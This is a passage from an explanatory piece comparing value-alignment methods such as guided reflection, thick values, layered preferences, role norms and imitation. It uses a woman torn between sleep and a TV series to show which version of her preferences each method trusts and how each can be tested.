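| Guided reflection | Her judgement after questioning counts for more than her judgement before it | Whatever she decides in the conversation |
| Thick values | Only what she sees as part of living well counts as a value | Sleep, unless watching is how she spends time with her sister |
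| Inferring values from values | She pursues means because of the ends they serve | Sleep, if she needs it for things she cares about more than the series |
| Liking | What she enjoys matters more than what merely attracts her | The series, if she enjoys it more than feeling rested |
| Layered preferences | Her layers should fit together, and her later self should approve | Gradual changes that bring her nights closer to her plans |
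| Role norms | The people who agreed the norms had the right to set them | What a good assistant would do, such as reminding her once |
| Imitation | What she would do is good enough | Another episode, eight nights out of ten |

Several of these methods trust a later version of the woman, which may be one an AI predicts, one a conversation with a chatbot produces, or the one she becomes after living with the system for years. Kanwal and Tran report that Carroll and colleagues found something similar in the methods already in use. Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning favour the preferences people had early on, when they gave the demonstrations. Training on human feedback favours what they think after an interaction, and recommender systems favour what they want in the moment. A developer who picks a method therefore also picks when the person's opinion counts.

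Guided reflection and imitation have the most direct test results, largely because researchers can compare their output with what a person said or did. Nobody can compare the output of extrapolated volition with the wiser self it is meant to predict. Guided reflection and imitation are therefore easier to improve, but a high score shows only that a system predicted what someone said or did on a particular occasion.
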